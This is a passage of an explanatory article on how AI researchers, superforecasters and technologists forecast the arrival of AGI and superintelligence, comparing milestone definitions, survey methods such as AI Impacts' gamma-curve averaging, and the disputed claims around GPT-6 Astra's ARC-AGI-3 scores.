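# When AGI will arrive and whether it leads to superintelligence: how AI researchers and technology forecasters disagree

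## What is being forecast, and who makes the forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in practically every field. AI researchers, specialist forecasters and the heads of AI companies have all given dates for the arrival of AGI, ranging from September 2026 to 2116. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI told reporters he believed his company had already achieved it. The 2116 date comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which AI researchers surveyed by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human job by then.

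Forecasters often mix the question of when AGI will arrive with the question of whether superintelligence will follow, quickly or at all. Someone could expect AGI within three years but only slow improvement for decades afterward, because chips, power stations and experiments take time whoever designs them. It is also possible to expect AGI no sooner than 2060 and superintelligence a few months later, on the argument that AI able to do AI research would improve itself in a loop (an "intelligence explosion"). Grace and colleagues separated the questions in their survey. They asked when machines would outperform people, and then how likely it was that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years and thirty years after that.

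The answers are partly linked, though, because the distance between AGI and superintelligence depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. Machines that beat people at every task are already a good part of the way to superintelligence, but those that beat people at most paid work may not be.

### How a timeline is stated

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the year in which that chance reaches 50%. People quote the median because it is short, but it leaves out most of the information in the forecast.

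Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on a website where anyone can post forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In August 2025, its 1,741 forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 28 November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with 1.4% assigned to dates after 2199. The median, 2032, is a fair summary, but it omits the one-in-four chance that the system was little more than two years away and the equal chance that it was more than sixteen years away.

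Forecasters can agree about the next year or so and disagree widely about later years, and their medians alone don't show this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published separate forecasts for a milestone in the automation of programming. The three work together at the AI Futures Project, a group that builds quantitative scenarios of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Halstead both give a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by January 2027, and Lifland gives the same chance by June of that year. Their medians are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The dates by which they give a 90% chance are much further apart: April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland's median is only 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, but he gives a 10% chance that the milestone is more than forty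 years away.

Forecasts also come with conditions, which people often leave out when they repeat the number. The AI Futures dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war or a worldwide ban could push the real date back without proving either forecast wrong.

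The condition matters most in the case of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026, gives 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI. But that is the median supposing that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, and the median expert put only 80% on that. Multiply the two and the chance of AGI by 2050 comes to about 40%. The year in which the chance passes 50% must then lie somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the experts' conditional 75% year. (This is rough, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

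Finally, a group's published curve may not match what anyone in the group believes. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and then averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2027. A typical respondent may not have believed this, since a small minority who were nearly certain of a very early date would produce the same figure.

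### The milestones

"AGI" refers to several related targets, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Most of the dates commonly cited for AGI are forecasts of one of seven such targets.

AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey by Grace and colleagues, mainly uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". These tasks include wiring a house and removing an appendix. The definition leaves out tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Because it concerns feasibility, a machine that could do the work counts even if no employer buys it.

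Full automation of labor (FAOL), AI Impacts' second term, arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents have put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues admit that they do not know why. It seems that FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks and FAOL requires only that the machines could be built, not that they exist.

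LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard does not rise if human workers later improve with the help of AI. Strictly, the panel forecasts the year in which more than half of its own members will agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own account words the definition differently, as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is much harder to beat than the 90th percentile, so it is somewhat unclear which standard the panelists had in mind.

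Metaculus has two questions. The easier one now concerns "weakly general AI", though it began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can

- reliably pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
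- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could do all of these easily, according to the question itself.

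The harder question, on the "first general AI system", has the same format. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a rival forecasting site, reproduces the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad question-and-answer test, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

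The AI Futures Project's milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Human programmers might still be useful at that point.

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in the magazine Information Age, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

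| Milestone | Physical work | Cost | Reliability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | All of it | Below human workers | Better than humans; no stated rate | Nobody; survey respondents judge for themselves |
| FAOL | All of it | Below human workers | Better than humans; no stated rate | Nobody; survey respondents judge for themselves |
| LEAP's AGI | None | Up to five times human labour | Beats the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks; no stated success rate per task | A majority of the panel |
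| Weakly general AI | None | No limit | Turing test "reliably"; set scores on written tests | Demonstration or developer's statement; a vote of three if disputed |
| First general AI system | One robotic assembly job | No limit | One success enough for the Turing test and the car; set scores on written tests | Demonstration, developer's statement or a vote of three |
| Automated coder | None | No figure, but the company's choice takes it into account | Good enough to go without engineers | The company's own preference |
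| OpenAI's charter AGI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

These differences in definition can move a forecast date by decades. If robots lag behind software, LEAP's AGI could exist long before HLMI does. An AI that does a lawyer's job but costs ten times a lawyer's salary would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition but may well count under OpenAI's charter. The definitions give the least attention to reliability. Most employers would want to know how often a system fails at a task it can do in principle, but only Metaculus specifies accuracy numerically, and only for written tests. LEAP's 90% refers to a share of tasks, not an accuracy rate.

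There is also a gap between a machine that exists and a changed economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, the moment products put it to use, and the moment it shows up in jobs and productivity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. But even a careful reader can lose hold of the distinction. Sarma and colleagues themselves write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey told respondents to think of feasibility and not adoption. In another passage they give HLMI the meaning it had in an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers checked it.)

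### A hard case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Astra is therefore an actual system that can be compared with the definitions of AGI.

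Much of the argument depended on one test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two results. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back) and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

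The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. At "low" effort, Astra got 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the other. OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official set-up held back its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The complaint has some force, because a person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly, and ARC Prize's human testers did not have that handicap. On the other hand, a common interface is the only fair way to compare companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

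OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and compares its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. On that harness, the gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra does well on efficiency within the games. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. But the result doesn't show that Astra can acquire any skill a human can, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much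 of life.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Before Astra appeared, Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success at particular tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that people who claim AGI tend to redefine the word first. Still, he called Astra "pretty impressive" and cited multiple reports of a genuine advance, in a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

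Forrester, a research firm, in turn criticizes Marcus's own handling of definitions. He had helped to write a definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which look more like superintelligence. Both complaints seem fair, because Huang named no standard for AGI, and no system can ever meet a standard that rises as systems improve.

Others questioned the motives behind the claims. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, the Spanish AI pioneer Ramón López de Mántaras called the AGI talk a marketing strategy to attract venture capital. That may be true, but a company's claims can be correct even when it has something to sell, so it is better to examine the definitions.

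Astra does not bring about HLMI or FAOL, because both also require machines to do all physical work, and neither Brockman nor Huang has produced evidence of anything like that. Based on what OpenAI has published, Astra does not count as Metaculus's first general AI system either, because the launch results include no robot assembling a model car. A developer's "confident credible statement" that the system meets Metaculus's criteria could also settle that question, but a remark about the "AGI era" does not qualify.

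The automated coder also looks some way off. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI was making programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. He thinks a roughly twentyfold speed-up would mark the automated coder. His estimate of the current speed-up is uncertain, with a lower bound of 1.04 times, and it predates the release of Astra. Even so, Astra would have had to close most of a tenfold gap for the automated coder to be near.

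Of the definitions Astra seems to fail, LEAP's is the most interesting because it covers the desk work that OpenAI advertises. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, 50.0% on the company's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data-science tasks. It gives no human scores for these tests, so the results cannot show directly how Astra compares with a 90th-percentile professional. But LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform such a professional on nine tasks in ten in every non-physical occupation, and these scores make it very hard to believe that Astra does. The formal judgment rests with LEAP's panelists, whose spring survey came before Astra.

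Astra is closer to meeting the conditions for weakly general AI than to reaching any other milestone. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the management scholar Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, all but the Atari game. He credited a different model for each condition, but Metaculus requires one system to meet all four. Astra may well be that system. A model that masters unfamiliar turn-based games might cope with Montezuma's Revenge, which runs in real time, but OpenAI's launch tables list no attempt at it. Outsiders also have almost no way to check whether a model's training data stayed within the limit of ten SAT exams if the company doesn't publish that data. The question remains open because this evidence is missing, though someone could produce most of it in an afternoon.

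No experiment could settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most hours, most wages or most kinds of job, and may or may not include work such as nursing and bricklaying. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Astra fails if the phrase covers a great deal of physical labour, but arguably passes if it means "most tasks at a computer". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said in the same interview that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

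Astra demonstrably meets none of the seven definitions. Anyone who dates AGI to September 2026 is relying on a looser definition than the surveys and panels use, or on a favourable reading of OpenAI's charter.

### Who makes the forecasts

The AI researchers in these surveys are people who publish in the main AI journals and conferences, wherever they work. The largest survey, by Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. These researchers know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

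Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists who proved unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within about a year. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone take part and pool the answers. Their questions need criteria that someone can eventually check, such as the model Ferrari, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that such narrow targets lead the platforms to forecast earlier dates.

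The remaining group, technologists, includes the leaders and staff of the companies that build the most advanced systems, and modellers like those at the AI Futures Project. They see the newest systems first or study the trends full time. Many of them also stand to gain or lose money or reputation depending on the answer.

These labels are useful, but they do not separate early forecasts from late ones. LEAP's "experts" include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists, and a conference author may well work for OpenAI or Google. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the field's most eminent academics, told CBS News in 2023 that general-purpose AI might be twenty years away or less. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the most influential forecast based on computing power, had a median around 2050, similar to that of LEAP's experts now, though she has since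 moved her forecast earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo share an office blog, a model and most of their evidence, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Sarma and colleagues find more widely that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

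## What surveys of AI researchers say about timing

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers the same questions about timing four times since 2016, so its survey is probably the best record of how their expectations have changed. The survey's most quoted figure is the year by which respondents, as a group, give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible. That year was 2061 in the first round and 2042 in the latest. In every round, respondents gave a much later date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

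| Round | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 on HLMI, 97 on FAOL | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, who give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in an appendix. The 2016 response rate comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes it only as somewhat higher than in 2023. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The figures for that round come from a press report by Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian news site, and not from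 the survey paper itself. (Portfolio.hu also gives 2059, not 2060, as the HLMI date for 2022.)

AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. An old suspicion about AI forecasts is that experts place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. Sarma and colleagues call this "moving horizon" bias and note that the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset. The AI Impacts results don't fit the pattern well, because the estimates got shorter. If they had stayed at 45 years, the 2024 answer would have been 2069. But the last two rounds fall within the 15-to-25-year range, so the next one or two will be a better test.

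Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its sample in that interval, from authors at two conferences to authors at six conferences and journals, but this doesn't seem to explain the change. In 2023, respondents who had published at the two original conferences and those who had not gave HLMI dates about three months apart.

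The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance has moved much less. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023, so it moved two years later overall, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three numbers and never sees or draws the curve that AI Impacts publishes. Half the respondents say in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" framing). The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" framing). For FAOL, the last interval is 50 years instead of 40 because of a mistake in an earlier round, which AI Impacts has kept for consistency.

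AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. A gamma curve rises from zero towards 100%, and two numbers determine its shape. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The result can differ a good deal from the view of the middle respondent. Suppose Ann sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 5 years, Bob within 30 and Carol within 100. The simplest curve in the gamma family keeps the arithmetic easy. With that curve, the chance that HLMI has not arrived halves every 5 years for Ann, every 30 for Bob and every 100 for Carol. If it halves every *m* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

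| Years from now | Ann | Bob | Carol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 21% | 7% | 34% |
| 20 | 94% | 37% | 13% | 48% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 19% | 56% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 69% | 29% | 66% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 90% | 50% | 80% |

The average passes 50% after about 22 years, eight years sooner than Bob's forecast, because Ann's near-certainty raises the average early on and Carol's doubt cannot pull it below what Ann and Bob contribute. Carol's doubt matters more in the long run, keeping the average under 90% for about 180 years, while Bob's forecast reaches 90% in 100.

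Now suppose that Carol answers "never". In the 2023 round, AI Impacts entered such answers as 100 million years, so her curve is practically zero for any date of interest. Bob's date hasn't changed, but the average now takes about 31 years to reach 50% and stays below 67% almost indefinitely.

The real data show the same pattern. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and compared the average curve with the median one, which takes the middle respondent's probability for each year. For both HLMI and FAOL, the median curve started below the average and later rose above it. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The median is less affected by extreme answers given without much thought, but it also gives less weight to a minority who may be right about an early arrival.

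He is more confident in another recommendation, to show how much respondents disagree, which a single date hides however carefully it is computed. In his version, which combines HLMI and FAOL, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048.

Adamczewski also found that the gamma curves often fit badly. A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points, and in the worst cases AI Impacts' method matched only two of them. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The combined result hardly changed, however, when he substituted curves that match every answer exactly.

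For 2023, Adamczewski also gives the median of the raw answers to each question, which doesn't depend on the curves or the averaging.

| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
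| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The survey's two main oddities are that forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are decades apart, and that the HLMI forecasts depend on whether AI Impacts asks for a year or a probability.

### Why HLMI and FAOL are so far apart

FAOL ought to come no later than HLMI, since jobs consist of tasks, yet respondents have put it between 56 and 104 years later.

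*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post that reproduces the 2023 results, explains that AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so individual participants may not have contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have given similar dates if they had understood both questions as describing the same event.

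Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap may be a framing effect, in which a question's wording rather than its content changes the answer, or that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they appear. They also point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

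The missing assumption cannot explain much. The median answer for arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If fear of disruption made all the difference, respondents would have to believe that a catastrophe large enough to stop AI research was more than 90% likely within 20 years. (This is rough, since it compares the medians of two groups, but the conclusion would survive a large error.)

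The warm-up questions are a better candidate. Someone who has just named the job they think is hardest to automate will date FAOL no earlier than the automation of that job. Someone who reads "every task" with no examples in mind may picture a very capable computer program and overlook physical work such as plumbing. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that the HLMI definition sets a high bar because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. The answers suggest that many respondents did not apply it so strictly. The combined 2023 results put HLMI before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, and before AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics. That order is impossible if HLMI includes every task, as its definition requires.

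This explanation is still an untested guess. AI Impacts could easily test it by asking half of the HLMI group about the occupations first. If that half's dates moved most of the way towards the FAOL dates, the occupation questions would explain most of the gap.

Another question from Grace and colleagues gives some support to the earlier date. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But human-level performance in one research area falls far short of automating all work, and the projection assumes a constant pace, although most respondents thought progress had sped up.

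Extrapolation is another reason to take the FAOL date less literally. In the fixed-years framing, nobody gave a probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, and the median answer at 50 years was only 10%. The published 50% date was 93 years ahead, so for half the sample, most of the rise towards 50% came from the fitted gamma curve rather than from their answers. A single date also can't show how divided opinion on FAOL is. Adamczewski found that the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near certainty.

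He proposes merging the two milestones, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This avoids favoring the more exciting half of the results, and he found evidence that HLMI has received far more coverage than FAOL. But 2073 lies between two answers that differ for an unknown reason. If one group misread its question, the other group's date is a better estimate than the merged one.

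### Asking for a year or for a probability

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had to name a year for each probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, while those who had to name a probability for each year put it at 2057. AI Impacts would have reported one of these dates if it had used only one framing. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the change that made the survey news, which was that the forecast had moved 13 years earlier since 2022.

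Grace and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and for milestones of all kinds. For retail sales, for example, the median respondent asked how likely AI was to reach the milestone by 2043 said 50%. Among respondents asked to name the year when the chance would be 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier, by Adamczewski's count.

The paper reports this effect openly and counts it as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, on the reasonable ground that a trivial change of wording should not move a well-founded opinion. It does not explain the effect. The fitted curves are not the cause, because the median raw answers already give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years in one framing and within 40 in the other. People asked for a number of years may count outwards from the present and stop too early. Or people asked for a probability for the next decade may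 feel that a modest number is safe, and then raise it too slowly for later dates. The survey does not show which framing comes closer to what people would say after longer thought.

AI Impacts sensibly combines the two framings, but the 2047 date depends on the decision to give each framing to half the sample. The trend toward shorter timelines is better supported. AI Impacts used both framings in every survey, and even the longer of the two answers in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

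### Who answers, and who is missing

The most common objection to AI Impacts' sampling is that few of the researchers on its list reply. For the newest survey round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If the nine in ten who didn't reply think differently about AI, the results could be badly misleading.

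AI Impacts has a fairly strong reply to concerns about response bias, though it applies to the 2023 round. A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Another large survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. The invitation described the subject vaguely as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views on AI risk would have little reason to join or stay away. AI Impacts offered respondents $50, after a pilot in which payment raised the response rate substantially. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so it is hard to argue that enthusiasts dominated the sample.

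Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women and highly cited authors were also less likely to take part. However, they found that most such traits, including citations and years in the field, had no statistically significant link with the date a person gave for HLMI.

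This check is useful, but it only compares respondents with non-respondents on traits that anyone can look up. Two people with the same employer and citation count may still differ in how seriously they take AGI. Grace also argues that people who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same answers as the rest, but this argument is based on the questions about human extinction and isn't direct evidence about dates. She acknowledges that some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of the non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely.

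The survey's lack of staff from the leading AI companies is a harder problem. AI Impacts invites researchers based on published papers, and those companies are publishing less in the conferences and journals it uses. The survey team therefore thinks that company staff probably have too little weight in the newest round, according to Portfolio.hu. Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot reveal this gap, and a higher response rate would not close it, because researchers who have stopped publishing are not invited. If company researchers expect HLMI as early as their employers' leaders do, 2042 is too late as a summary of the whole field, though it may be a fair summary of people who publish.

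Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that surveys of AI researchers also over-represent optimists about the field's potential, since people who doubt that AI will go far have less reason to make a career of it. This selection effect would apply to the whole list of researchers, so improving the invitations could not remove it.

Where respondents studied is the only personal trait clearly linked to their timing estimates. In 2023, those with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined, and in all three rounds up to then they expected it significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. The cause is unclear. Asian-educated respondents made up nearly 40% of those whose region appears in the HLMI results. If their share rose by ten percentage points, the combined date would be roughly a year earlier even if nobody changed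 their mind. They were also somewhat less likely than average to respond, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The newest data were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so everyone answered before seeing any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026. This matters because opinion had been changing quickly. The median moved by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months before the 2023 survey, and by another five in the fourteen months after it. If it had kept moving at the slower rate, a survey in September 2026 would have put HLMI in the mid-2030s. This extrapolates from a single interval and could easily be wrong in either direction, but it suggests that 2042 better reflects what publishing researchers thought at the end of 2024 than what they think now.

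### An older survey and a newer poll

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known earlier survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human was 2040, and the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. Among the most-cited authors, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

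Those dates are similar to the recent ones, but Müller and Bostrom asked about a much easier milestone than HLMI. They also asked only for years at given probabilities, the framing that produces earlier answers. The half of AI Impacts' 2023 sample that was asked the same way also gave 2040, but for the harder milestone. If the two groups were otherwise alike, researchers had become considerably more optimistic about the pace of progress. They were not entirely alike, because more than a third of Müller and Bostrom's replies came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI.

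The newest poll comes from Cybernews, an online publication, which surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training.

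The Cybernews poll is too weak to show that timelines have shortened sharply since AI Impacts' last round. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 participants at random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight points each way, and the 66% about nine. The participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, but preprints counted, so the requirement was looser than AI Impacts' requirement of a paper at one of six venues. Playtech.ro's account includes no response rate and no comparison with people who declined. The timing may also have affected the answers, because the poll opened only weeks after executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had announced that AGI was here.

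The definition probably matters most. Cybernews asked about intellectual work only, set no limit on cost and left "a wide range" for each participant to interpret. A researcher could believe that such a system already exists but that machines able to rewire a house and perform surgery more cheaply than people are twenty years away. That researcher would be among the 22.3% in the Cybernews poll and close to the median in AI Impacts' newest round.

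## What forecasters say about timing

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, draws on a wider range of people than AI Impacts does. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) invited the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI and plan to survey the same panel every month for at least three years. The panel's superforecasters and experts give dates for AGI within three years of each other, while forecasters on Metaculus expect it about twenty years sooner than either group.

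### Who sits on the panel

In total, 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Even so, staff of the leading AI companies were less willing to take part, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who replied. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good, were more willing, at 14% of invitations and 28% of replies. These ties were counted broadly and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both imbalances by "raking", a method common in opinion polling that adjusts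 the weight of each reply, one trait at a time, until the sample resembles the invitation list. Company staff then counted for 16% of the sample and people with ties to effective altruism for 12%, and the main results hardly changed. This suggests that the mix of people had little effect on the results, but it can't show whether the company staff who replied think like their colleagues who didn't.

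The panel also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Members of the public, 1,400 in all, also answer the same questions, and Murphy and colleagues weight their replies to match the American population. Most of these 1,400 people had shown unusual commitment in earlier studies.

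Experts get about $167 for each survey they complete, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Superforecasters nonetheless spent the most time on a survey, with a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

Besides the fee, panelists can win prizes for accuracy. The prizes use proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. A simple example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

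The prizes for many of the panel's questions will depend on outside data, such as the best score by any AI on a mathematics test. For others, including the AGI question, they will depend on what the panel itself says at the time. The AGI question runs to 2100, but Murphy and colleagues have committed to only three years of surveys, so the prizes probably give panelists little reason to think hard about whether to say 2045 or 2055.

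### The panel's date for AGI

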